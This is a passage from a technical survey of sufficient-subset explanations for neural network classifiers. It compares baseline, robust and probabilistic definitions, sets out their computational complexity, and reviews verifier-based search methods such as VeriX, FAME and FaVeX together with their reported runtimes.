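Their lemma uses a set K of settings for the features outside the subset. A multiple-context sufficient explanation is a subset that preserves the decision under every setting in K and contains no smaller subset that also does. The lemma states that these explanations are equivalent to abductive explanations when K contains all possible settings. In the proof, K is the whole feature space, so every free feature can take every value in its domain, and the two definitions impose the same requirement.

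The lemma is correct, but it does not apply to explanations tested with fewer replacements. In the paper's experiments, ReX sets every masked pixel to 0, so it tests only one of the 256 values that the lemma requires for an 8-bit greyscale pixel. In the paper's ladybug example, the image that ResNet50 labelled "eft" keeps all the sufficient pixels. That image is in the feature space, so those pixels are not an abductive explanation.

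Kelly and Chockler also define a version in which K contains every partial masking of the image, so each free pixel has either its original value or the mask value. Their algorithm only approximates this by testing two images at each step, one that shows only the highest-ranked pixels and one that masks only those pixels.

If K includes the fully masked image, every multiple-context explanation contains a single-mask explanation, because it must also pass the single-mask test. Another lemma in the paper states the reverse, that every multiple-context explanation lies inside some single-mask explanation. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 when x1 = 1, except when x2 = 1 and x3 = 0. For the input 111 with baseline 000, the only single-mask explanation is {1}, which omits feature 3. The only abductive explanation is {1,3}, because feature 3 is needed to guarantee the output.

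The small subsets that ReX finds, which averaged about 4% of the image across three classifiers, therefore have only baseline sufficiency. Kelly and colleagues' 2026 paper still defines a sufficient explanation relative to one predefined masking value.

### Which rule suits which use

A baseline is easiest to justify when the model's inputs will have the same gaps in actual use. If a hospital's records often lack a test result and its software always enters the same code for a missing value, replacing the result with that code produces a realistic input. This choice is better supported if the training data contained similar gaps and the model remains accurate when as many values are missing as the method removes.

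Choosing a radius ε requires evidence about the changes that will occur. Wu and colleagues applied their method to a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They set ε to 5% and suggested that the estimate would remain acceptable under modest changes, such as weather-related changes in brightness. But weather also changes the pixels that the explanation holds fixed, and the proof doesn't cover that. An explanation within ε fits better when only some inputs are secure, such as when an attacker can alter one sensor by a known amount. If the attacker can enter any value, as on an application form, the proof should cover every combination that the form accepts.

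Real data is the best check on a claim about typical cases. In a table with a few categories per column, an analyst can collect other rows that share the values in the subset and count how often the model makes the same decision. This test needs neither a baseline nor a generator. It doesn't work for photographs, because two photographs almost never share the exact values of hundreds of pixels.

Someone who wants to know what a model has learned may have to use unrealistic inputs, because only those can separate features that always occur together. An analyst can then test directly for the risk that Hase and colleagues describe by trying several baselines and training several copies of the model from different random starts. If the copies make the same predictions on ordinary inputs but a subset is sufficient for only some of them, the result probably depends on how each copy happens to respond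 to the mask.

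## How close to smallest each method gets

The rule for handling missing features also limits how small a subset a search can guarantee. The key property is monotonicity, which means that a sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added to it.

### Why one pass is enough under the robust rule

Let A(S) be the set of permitted inputs that agree with x on every feature in S. The set S is robustly sufficient if the model makes the same decision on all of A(S). If a larger set S′ contains S, every input that agrees with x on S′ also agrees with x on S, so A(S′) lies inside A(S). Any set that contains a robustly sufficient set is therefore robustly sufficient too. This monotonicity holds whether the permitted inputs are the whole domain or only those within a radius ε of x.

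If sufficiency is monotone, a single-removal minimal subset is also subset-minimal. Suppose S is single-removal minimal but contains a smaller sufficient set U. Some feature i is in S but not in U, so S without i still contains U and is sufficient by monotonicity. This contradicts the assumption that removing any single feature makes S insufficient.

This is also why the deletion search used with verifiers needs only one pass. If a counterexample makes the search keep a feature, that counterexample is still valid after the search frees other features, so the search doesn't need to recheck that feature.

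A subset-minimal answer can still be much larger than the minimum. Bassan, Huang and Katz give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when

x1 or (x2 and x3).

For the input 111, both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal. A search that tries feature 1 first frees it and then has to keep the other two. If the second set had n − 1 features instead of two, the same search would return all n − 1, even though feature 1 alone is sufficient. The order in which the search tries features can therefore greatly affect the size of its answer. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses a heuristic to estimate each feature's importance and tries to free the least important ones first, which makes a small answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

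### Why removal can miss a smaller subset under the baseline rule

The baseline rule is not monotone, so adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. For the classifier (x1 and x2) or (x4 and not x3), with input 1111 and baseline 0000, {4} is sufficient but {3,4} is not.

One deletion pass can then stop at a set that is not even single-removal minimal. Suppose it tries the features in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. It cannot remove feature 1, because {2,3,4} gives 0. It removes features 3 and 2 but cannot remove feature 4, so it returns {1,4}. Feature 1 is now unnecessary, because {4} is sufficient. Repeating the pass until no feature can be removed would fix this.

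SIS reaches single-removal minimality differently, by comparing all the remaining features before each removal. It can still miss a much smaller subset. Suppose a model has three features, a, b and c, and the threshold τ is 0.7.

| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| {a,b,c} | 1.0 |
| {b,c} | 0.5 |
| {a,b}, {a,c} | 0.1 |
| {a} | 1.0 |
| {b}, {c}, none | 0 |

Backward selection removes feature a first, because that leaves a score of 0.5, the highest after any single removal. It then tests only sets without a, none of which reaches the 0.7 threshold. When it restores the features, it reaches the threshold only once all three are back, so it returns {a,b,c}. It never tests {a}, which is sufficient alone.

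Proposition 1 of Carter and colleagues holds here, because removing any one feature from {a,b,c} lowers the score to 0.5 or less and no smaller set on the search path is sufficient. The gap between the size of the returned set and the minimum can also grow with the number of features. Let the full set and {a} score 1.0, every other set containing feature a score 0.1, and every non-empty set without feature a score 0.5. The search again removes feature a first, and it returns all n features even though {a} alone is sufficient.

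The ladybug photograph showed that real classifiers can break monotonicity too, but one example does not show how often backward selection removes the wrong feature in practice.

### No fast search avoids this on every network

A better search could handle the three-feature example, but Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that no polynomial-time search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal answer for every neural network, even with a single fixed baseline. In a polynomial-time search, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproved belief that some problems whose answers can be checked in polynomial time cannot be solved in polynomial time.

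Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to the n variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. No fast general method is known for this problem. If setting every variable to true makes the formula true, the problem is solved. Otherwise, they build a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true or when all n inputs are 1, and explain its decision on the input 11…1 with the baseline 00…0.

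Keeping a subset of features now means setting those variables to true and the rest to false. A subset smaller than the full set is sufficient exactly when that assignment satisfies the formula. If the formula has no solution, only the full set is sufficient, so a search for a subset-minimal answer must return it. Otherwise, a smaller subset is sufficient, and the search must return one. A search that always succeeded would therefore solve the satisfiability problem.

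SIS runs the model about n²/2 times to find one subset. Because this is polynomial, SIS, like any other polynomial-time method, cannot guarantee subset-minimality on every network unless P = NP. Under the robust rule, n tests of subsets are enough, but each test may be very hard to compute. The baseline rule requires only one model run per test, but the search may have to examine a huge number of subsets.

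The probabilistic rule has the same weakness. Bassan, Huang and Katz consider a classifier that outputs 1 when x1 or x2 is 1, and explain its decision on the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1. With both features drawn uniformly, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing x1 at 0 lowers this probability to 1/2, and fixing x2 at 1 raises it to 1. Arenas and colleagues proved that finding a subset-minimal answer under this rule is NP-hard even for decision trees.

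Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that averaging over inputs restores monotonicity. The average is the probability that the model gives the same class to two random inputs that agree on the features in S, and it never falls when S gains a feature. In the example, it is 5/8 when S is empty and 3/4 when S contains feature 1. Fixing feature 1 makes the decision on 01 less certain, but the gain on inputs where x1 is 1 outweighs this loss. If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, a greedy search then finds a subset-minimal answer in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But that answer describes which features matter across the dataset, so it cannot explain a particular decision.

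### How hard it is to find the minimum

To measure how hard it is to find a minimum, researchers usually study the problem of deciding whether a sufficient subset with at most k features exists. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló and colleagues determined how hard this is for the robust rule and networks with binary inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), an early version of their 2021 paper, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues did the same for the probabilistic rule and logical circuits. Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended these results to more general ReLU networks and added the baseline rule.

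| Rule | Finding the minimum | Approximation factor that is also hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | n^(1−α) |
| Robust | Σ2P-complete | n^(1/2−α) |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−α) |

Here α is any positive number, however small. An approximation factor of 10 means the answer never has more than ten times as many features as the minimum.

A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. Under the baseline rule, the subset is the proof, because running the model once is enough to check that it is sufficient. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

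Under the robust rule, a subset alone does not prove that it is sufficient, because somebody still has to show that no counterexample exists. Barceló and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-complete for networks. One counterexample quickly shows that a subset fails, but no known type of short proof works for every sufficient subset. The class Σ2P covers problems that combine a choice with a check of this kind, such as whether a player in a board game has a move that no reply can defeat. Even if the verifier answered every query instantly, finding the minimum would still require a search through the subsets.

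When inputs are continuous, writing down a counterexample might take a very large number of digits. Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid this by instead specifying which ReLUs are on and which are off. The network is then linear, and linear programming can quickly check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists.

Under the probabilistic rule, testing a subset means counting how many ways of filling in the other features preserve the decision. PP is the class of problems that involve deciding whether more than half of all possibilities have some property, and NP^PP combines such a problem with a choice, here the choice of subset. Macdonald and colleagues note that researchers assume NP^PP to be significantly harder than NP or PP. Wäldchen and colleagues' result covers thresholds δ from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. At δ = 1, the test only checks whether any exception exists, which requires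 no counting.

Sampling usually makes this test easy, except when the true probability is very close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version that accepts either answer when the probability is slightly below δ. This version doesn't require exact counting, but approximating the size of the smallest subset is still NP-hard.

### Finding a clique by explaining a classifier

Bassan, Eliav and Gur link the baseline rule to the NP-hard problem of finding the largest clique in a graph. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges), and a clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined by an edge.

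Take three vertices with a single edge between 1 and 2. The largest clique is {1,2}. To turn the graph into a classifier, give each vertex a binary feature and output 1 unless two vertices without an edge between them are both switched on. Vertex 3 has no edges, so the formula is

(not x1 or not x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

A network with one hidden layer can compute this. Let

h1 = max(0, x1 + x3 − 1)

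h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1),

and output 1 when h1 + h2 is below 0.5. Each hidden neuron detects one forbidden pair.

The input is 000, which gives 1, and the baseline is 111, which gives 0. Removing a feature switches its vertex on, so the output stays 1 exactly when the vertices of the removed features form a clique.

| Features kept | Model receives | Output | Vertices switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
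| none | 111 | 0 | {1,2,3}, not a clique |
| {1} | 011 | 0 | {2,3}, not a clique |
| {2} | 101 | 0 | {1,3}, not a clique |
| {3} | 110 | 1 | {1,2}, a clique |
| {1,2} | 001 | 1 | {3}, a clique |

The minimum sufficient subset is {3}, and the vertices outside it form the largest clique. The same relationship holds for any graph, so a fast method for finding minimum sufficient subsets would also find largest cliques quickly. The set {1,2} is subset-minimal but twice the size of the minimum, and SIS can return {1,2} if it breaks the first tie by removing feature 3.

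### How hard it is to get close

Bassan, Eliav and Gur also use this construction to argue that nobody can guarantee a subset within a factor of n^(1−α) of the smallest under the baseline rule. The result is correct, but this argument doesn't prove it. In a graph of 1,000 vertices whose largest clique has 500, a search that finds a clique of one vertex is off by a factor of 500. The subsets corresponding to these two cliques contain 999 and 500 features, a factor of only about two.

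The smallest sufficient subset for these classifiers is easy to approximate. The kept features must include at least one vertex from every pair of vertices not joined by an edge. A simple method picks such a pair with neither vertex kept, keeps both, and repeats until no such pair remains. The smallest subset must include at least one vertex from each chosen pair, so the result is at most twice as large.

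A modified version of the satisfiability proof does give the factor. It uses, for example, a formula with 10 variables that is false when they are all true and when they are all false. The network takes these variables and 990 extra features as input, and outputs 1 when the formula is true or when all 1,000 features are 1. The input is again all ones and the baseline all zeros. If the formula has a solution, at most nine features are enough. If it has none, all 1,000 are necessary. A method guaranteed to come within a factor of 100 would return at most 900 features in the first case, so its answer would show whether the formula has a solution. Making the number of extra features a larger power of the number of variables brings the factor as close to n as desired.

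If the smallest sufficient subset contains at least one feature, keeping all n features gives a subset at most n times as large. A general guarantee can therefore be hardly better than no search. Bassan, Huang and Katz state that no bounded approximation exists for a single decision, but this is too strong, because the factor of n is a bound unless the empty set is sufficient.

The factor for the robust rule is smaller because the proof copies some variables of a logical problem many times. Since n variables can become as many as n² features, a factor close to n in the original problem becomes roughly the square root of the number of features. The smaller factor does not show that robust subsets are easier to approximate.

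### Models that are easier to explain

Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of model with binary inputs. The last column of the table covers the problem of counting how many ways of filling in the free features give a particular output. This count gives the exact probability of that output when the free features are drawn uniformly. A #P-complete problem is a counting problem at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

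| Model | Check robust sufficiency | Find the robust minimum | Count exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Decision tree | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ2P-complete | #P-complete |

For a linear classifier, the most a free feature can lower the score does not depend on the other features. The smallest sufficient subset therefore consists of the features that could lower the score most, and sorting features by that amount finds it. For a decision tree, a subset-minimal robust answer is easy to find, but the smallest one is still hard to find.

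Linear classifiers are easier than trees under the robust rule, but exact counting is harder for them than for trees. The difficulty of exact counting matters less in practice because a fast method can approximate the count for a linear classifier as closely as desired. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for ReLU networks.

The problem remains hard for shallow networks. The clique example needs only one hidden layer, and Barceló and colleagues report that all their hardness results for networks hold with a small, fixed number of layers.

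### What the results mean for a particular network

If the usual assumptions hold, these results rule out a method that is both fast and guaranteed for every network. A particular trained network may still be easy to explain, because the networks in the proofs encode logical formulas and training may produce much simpler behaviour. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the limits do not directly apply to the running times of heuristics.

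Finding the smallest sufficient subset gets harder as the number of features grows. A collision-avoidance network with five inputs has only 32 subsets of inputs, so a complete verifier could test them all and find the minimum. SIS may also find the minimum for a large photograph, but its guarantee is not enough to tell when it has.

Under the robust rule, a lower bound on subset size can show how close an answer is to the minimum. Bassan and Katz look for features that can each change the decision while all the others stay fixed. Every sufficient subset contains all of these features, so their number is a lower bound. In the four-feature classifier, changing feature 1 or feature 2 alone changes the output, so both belong to every robust subset. Since {1,2} is sufficient, it must be the minimum.

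Every sufficient subset must contain each feature that can change the decision alone, and at least one feature from each pair of other features that can change it together. The number of these single features, plus the size of the smallest set that includes a feature from every pair, is a lower bound on the size of a sufficient subset. If the search finds a subset of seven features and the lower bound is five, that subset is at most 7/5 times the minimum size.

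Extending this idea to groups of every size gives an exact method. At each step, the search finds the smallest set that contains a feature from every group found so far, and the verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If it is, no smaller sufficient set exists. If not, the counterexample gives a new group. The number of groups can grow exponentially, and finding the smallest set with a feature from every group is NP-hard.

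These bounds depend on monotonicity, which the baseline rule can violate. In the four-feature input, removing feature 1 changes the output, so {2, 3, 4} is not sufficient, even though {4} is.

A verifier that relies on approximate bounds can leave unnecessary features in the final subset. Boumazouza and colleagues estimate this excess in *FAME* by letting one more feature vary and searching for a counterexample. If they find one, the feature is necessary within that subset. The number of features without a counterexample is an upper bound on the excess, and an exact verifier can then test those features.

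### Guarantees by method

The table gives the guarantees for a general neural network. "None" means that the method has not been proven to meet any standard of minimality, although its answer may still be small.

| Method | Sufficiency of the result | Guaranteed minimality |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient mask before rounding | none for a subset | none |
| Gradient mask, with features restored by weight until the decision returns | baseline | none |
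| SIS | baseline | single-removal minimal |
| Batched Gradient SIS | baseline | none |
| ReX | baseline | none |
| Anchors | probabilistic, estimated by sampling | none |
| Deletion with a complete verifier, every query finished | robust over the chosen region | subset-minimal |
| Deletion with some queries unresolved | robust over the chosen region | none, but the unresolved queries limit the excess |
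| *FAME* without exact refinement | robust within ε | none, but attacks can limit the excess |
| Exact search using groups of features and a complete verifier | robust over the chosen region | minimum, if the search finishes |

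## How the computing time grows

SIS runs the model a huge number of times, but each run is quick. A verifier search makes only one query per feature, though a single query can take minutes or time out.

### Counting runs and queries

With p features, BackSelect tests p removals in the first round, p − 1 in the next, and so on down to 1. The total is

p(p + 1)/2.

A full search takes 524,800 runs for a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, and about 1.26 billion runs for a 224 by 224 photograph, which has 50,176. If each run takes a thousandth of a second, the search takes nine minutes for the small image and more than two weeks for the photograph. A graphics processor can shorten this time by running many masked copies at once, but doubling an image's width and height still multiplies the number of runs by about 16.

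Batched Gradient SIS needs about 502 gradient calculations for the photograph, because it masks 100 pixels per round and replaces all the tests in a round with one gradient calculation. If each round still tested every remaining pixel, the search would take about 12.6 million runs.

The deletion search with a verifier needs only p queries, and on a small network they are fast. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) ran it on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 measurements. Each explanation took 13 queries. On average, it took 0.08 seconds and kept about eight features. The paper's own method needs one query, but instead of a subset it returns an average of 51 inequalities that relate the features to each other.

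The time a query takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Even with a limit of 60 seconds per query, a pass over 1,024 pixels can take 17 hours.

The total time is the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query. Researchers have worked on both.

### Ordering features and testing them in batches

VeriX, the method of Wu and colleagues, measures how sensitive the model is to each feature on its own, then tries to free the features it is least sensitive to first, since the verifier is most likely to succeed with those. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues compared this order with two others on a network for handwritten digits. Explanations averaged 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 when they ranked pixels by Shapley value, and 231 when they went through the image in its usual order. The time hardly changed (90, 93 and 98 seconds), because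 every order needs a query for each pixel.

The 2024 successor, VeriX+, saves queries by testing features in batches, which Boumazouza and colleagues describe as a binary search. The verifier tries to prove that the decision holds when half of the features vary together. If it succeeds, the search frees them all with that one query. If not, the search splits the half in two and tries again. This gives the same result as testing one feature at a time in the same order, because a feature that can vary along with the rest of its batch can also vary with only part of it.

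Testing features in batches saves more queries when the explanation needs fewer features. Suppose a search starts by testing all 1,024 features at once and splits each failing batch in half. It takes 21 queries if the explanation needs only one feature, but 2,047 if it needs all 1,024, which is almost twice as many as testing them one by one.

Batches work best when the features that can be freed are next to each other in the order. VeriX+ therefore ranks each feature by how low the winning class's score could fall if only that feature varied. De Palma and colleagues rank by the winning class's lead over the next-highest class, since the decision depends on that lead. On a 20-neuron traffic-sign network, explanations averaged 737 pixels with the VeriX order, 357 with the VeriX+ order and 352 with the order from De Palma and colleagues. Most of the reduction came with VeriX+, and on some digit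 networks its order still gave the smallest explanations.

### Why separate tests cannot free features together

A batch query is reliable because all the features in the batch vary at once. Separate queries for those features could run in parallel, but they would not justify freeing them all together, as the two-feature network showed.

Two features may be safe to free separately but not together, because freeing each one can reduce the winning class's lead. Suppose that lead is 1.0, and freeing feature 1 can reduce it by up to 0.6 and freeing feature 2 by up to 0.7. The decision survives either change alone, but both together can reduce the lead by up to 1.3, which is enough to change the decision. A yes-or-no check of whether the decision survives does not measure how much each feature can reduce the lead.

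The search can, however, look for necessary features in parallel and keep all those it finds, because a counterexample remains valid no matter how many other features the search frees later.

*FAME*, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many features at once by calculating how much of the lead each one can use up. It encloses the network's scores between linear functions of the input, which gives a bound for every rival class i:

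score of class i − score of the winning class ≤ b_i + Σ c_ij,

where the sum runs over the freed features j. The number −b_i is the lead that the bound guarantees at the original input, and c_ij is the most that feature j can take away from it. If the right-hand side is at most 0 for every rival, the method can free all of those features together.

This works like a budget. In an example from the paper, the guaranteed lead is 10 over one rival and 20 over another.

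| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Larger share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The method frees feature 3 first because it uses the smallest share of its tighter budget. It then frees feature 1, bringing the totals to 5 and 11. Adding feature 2 would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so feature 2 stays fixed. Finding the largest set that fits every budget is NP-hard when there are several rivals, but in a single round this greedy choice came within nine features of the largest set on average.

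If every feature can vary, the bounds are loose and may leave no budget. *FAME* therefore calculates them for inputs in which at most m features change, and frees no more than m at a time. It then recalculates the bounds with those features free and looks for more to free. When it finds no more, it tests the remaining features individually with the same kind of bound. An optional last stage runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier to remove any features that the bounds were too loose to free.

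Boumazouza and colleagues tested this on four small networks, two for MNIST digits and two for GTSRB traffic-sign photographs. The table gives the average number of features kept and the time per explanation.

| Network | VeriX+ | *FAME*, bounds only | *FAME* with exact last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
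| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The bounds alone were faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. The explanations were larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. Even without the exact stage, a *FAME* explanation can be smaller than one from VeriX+, because VeriX+ guarantees a subset-minimal explanation but not the smallest one.

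*FAME* also reports results for a residual network with five convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The exact method ran out of time or memory. One round of *FAME* freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. The full procedure without exact refinement adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241, so the two averages presumably cover different images. With 241 pixels freed, an explanation keeps more than three quarters of the photograph.

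### Trying cheap bounds before an exact solver

Bounds can also speed up a search that still tests one feature at a time. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact solver only when a simple interval calculation fails to settle the query.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its hidden neurons are

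h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2).

Class A scores h1 + h2 and class B scores h1 − h2. For the input (0.7, 0.2), A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4. If x2 varies over its whole range, h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.2 and h2 lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Class A then scores at least 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, and class B at most 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. Class A always scores higher, so the search can free x2 without calling the solver.

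If x1 varies instead and x2 stays at 0.2, the same calculation puts A's score between 0.2 and 1.4 and B's between −0.3 and 0.9. The intervals overlap, so they settle nothing, and the search has to call the solver. (The two classes tie whenever x1 is at most 0.2, so x1 has to stay in the explanation.)

The intervals are still useful when they overlap. If they show that a neuron is always on or always off, the method removes its yes-or-no switch from the solver's problem, which leaves fewer cases to check. In most of the tests, this removed more than half of the switches.

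Gomes and colleagues compared their method with the original method by Ignatiev and colleagues, which sends every query to the solver. Both return the same explanations and cover the whole input domain. On a digit network with 64 inputs and six layers of 12 neurons, the newer method cut the average time per input from 19.5 to 2.1 seconds. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs and six layers of eight neurons, it cut the average from 459 to 126 seconds.

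However, the new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly the smaller ones. On the six-layer MNIST network, it cut the solver's time over 20 images from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds, but the total was still 2,513 seconds. Nearly all of that time therefore went on computing intervals and adjusting constraints, so the paper is wrong to call this overhead minimal. A faster implementation of those steps might help more than a better solver.

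Queiroz and colleagues simplify the solver's problem in another way, by cutting the input domain into two or three slices and simplifying the network within each. This saved up to about 40% of the time on deeper networks. On smaller ones, handling several slices often took more time than the simplification saved.

### Running queries on a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues reduce the time per query by shrinking the network. Many neurons behave almost identically over the inputs that a query covers. For example, a sigmoid neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and for many inputs it is very close to 1.

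Suppose three such neurons always have outputs between 0.98 and 1, and feed into a neuron in the next layer with weights 2, −1 and 3. Their combined contribution lies between 3.90 and 4.02. The method deletes the three neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's input. The smaller network produces a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every rival, the subset is sufficient for the original network too.

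A failed query on the smaller network is harder to interpret, because the intervals may be too wide. The method therefore runs the counterexample through the original network. If the original network's decision also changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the method restores some of the deleted neurons and repeats the query. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% each time, so it returns to the full network only if no smaller network can resolve the query.

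On a traffic-sign network, an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. The savings per explanation were smaller, since some features needed several attempts:

| Images | Full network | With smaller networks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

Both versions reach the same explanation given enough time. With a limit of 100 seconds, the MNIST explanations averaged 204 pixels with smaller networks and 409 without them, because the slower search had freed fewer pixels when it stopped. The explanations are valid only for very small changes: ε was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

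Bassan and colleagues also explained the largest of the aircraft-taxiing networks that Wu and colleagues had used. Their method took 36 seconds per explanation, compared with the 8,815 seconds reported for VeriX. Much of that gap may come from differences in the verifier and the computer, since nobody ran the two methods under the same conditions.

### Reusing work from earlier queries

Consecutive queries in a deletion search are nearly identical, because each usually frees just one more feature than the last. FaVeX, the algorithm of De Palma and colleagues, uses this similarity in two ways.

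One way to save computing time is to reuse the cases into which the verifier split the previous query. In one step of a nine-feature example, the verifier divides a query into three cases, depending on whether certain neurons are on or off. The next query frees one more feature and starts from those three cases instead of working them out again.

FaVeX also speeds up the search for counterexamples. During each search, it records the input that came closest to changing the decision. In the next query, it starts from that input and varies only the newly freed feature, trying 128 starting values in parallel. This covers a tiny but promising part of the permitted region, and a counterexample found there ends the query at once.

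FaVeX begins with the binary search of VeriX+, but once it finds one feature it cannot free, it tests the rest one at a time. By then, long runs of features that it can free are unlikely, so testing more batches would mostly waste queries.

De Palma and colleagues ran all three searches with the same verifier and the same order of features. The table gives averages over 100 images for networks with two hidden layers.

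| Images | ReLU neurons | Pixels kept | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 20 | 71 | 183 s | 65 s | 21 s |
| GTSRB, ε = 0.05 | 20 | 352 | 518 s | 345 s | 26 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 100 | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| GTSRB, ε = 0.1 | 100 | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 100 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

On the GTSRB network with 100 neurons, saving the cases reduced the time from 477 to 275 seconds. Adding the faster search for counterexamples reduced it to 55 seconds, and then adding individual feature tests after the first failure reduced it to 30.

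On much larger networks, saving the cases did not help, probably because a split useful for one query is unlikely to be useful for the next. Binary search was slower than testing one feature at a time in three of four comparisons, because the explanations were large and most batches failed.

### When the verifier cannot decide

In the nine-feature example, the usual deletion search kept feature 6 because the verifier found a counterexample, but kept features 7 and 9 only because their queries timed out. De Palma and colleagues propose sorting the features into three groups: invariant features, which the verifier proved safe to free; counterfactual features, for which it found a counterexample; and unknown features, for which it did neither.

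Their search lets unknown features vary in later queries. In the example, the verifier first proves that features 1 to 5 can safely vary, then finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on feature 7. Feature 7 is unknown, so it varies along with features 1 to 5 when the search reaches feature 8. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The explanation is {6, 7, 8, 9}, with 7 as the only unknown.

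This explanation is larger than {6, 7, 9}, and feature 8 is unnecessary. The usual search had already proved that features 1 to 5 and feature 8 can all vary without changing the decision if feature 7 stays fixed. A counterexample in the new search shows that the decision can change when the tested feature varies together with the invariant and unknown features, but not that every sufficient subset needs the tested feature. The example also conflicts with the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any other feature along with the invariant ones.

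The benefit appears on networks too large for the verifier to settle most queries. De Palma and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, one with about 24,600 ReLU neurons and another with about 230,000 neurons and 17 million weights. They limited each query to 60 seconds and used FaVeX for both kinds of search.

| ReLU neurons and images | Search | Pixels kept | Counterfactual | Unknown | Time per image |
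|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600, MNIST | usual | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 min |
| 24,600, MNIST | three groups | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 min |
| 24,600, CIFAR-10 | usual | 461 | 0 | 461 | 2.5 h |
| 24,600, CIFAR-10 | three groups | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 min |
| 230,000, MNIST | usual | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 h |
| 230,000, MNIST | three groups | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 min |
| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | usual | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 h |
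| 230,000, CIFAR-10 | three groups | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 h |

The usual search averaged between 45 minutes and about seven hours per image without finding a counterexample, so it could not show that any of the pixels it kept were necessary. This is probably because freeing one more pixel often creates a region that is too complicated for a proof but has few or no counterexamples. When unknown pixels can vary too, the region grows after every timeout, and counterexamples become easier to find. Finding counterexamples also saves time, because a query stops as soon as it finds one.

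These results come from ten images per dataset for the smaller network and three for the larger. De Palma and colleagues also used networks trained to make verification easier, so an ordinary network of the same size could be harder to explain. The explanations for the larger network kept 58% of the pixels in a digit and 72% in a photograph. Under a time limit, some of the added difficulty of a larger network appears as extra pixels in the explanation instead of longer running time, so running times alone understate how fast the problem grows.

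### Transformers and language models

For text, the number of features depends on whether the search removes words or sentences. A full backward selection on 200 words takes 20,100 model runs, or about five and a half hours with a large language model that needs one second per run. If the same text has ten sentences and the search removes whole sentences, it takes 55 runs, or less than a minute. Removing single words from a 2,000-word prompt would take about 23 days. Removing whole sentences makes the search practical, but the explanation cannot show which words within a sentence mattered.

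This arithmetic applies to any model, including a transformer, because a baseline test needs only the model's output. Verified explanations depend on the model's internal structure. Transformers multiply together quantities that each depend on the input, and these products are harder to bound tightly than a ReLU. De Palma and colleagues test only feedforward ReLU networks and say that verification must improve before the method can be used at larger scale on other architectures. They add that the method may need substantial changes for text, because words are discrete.

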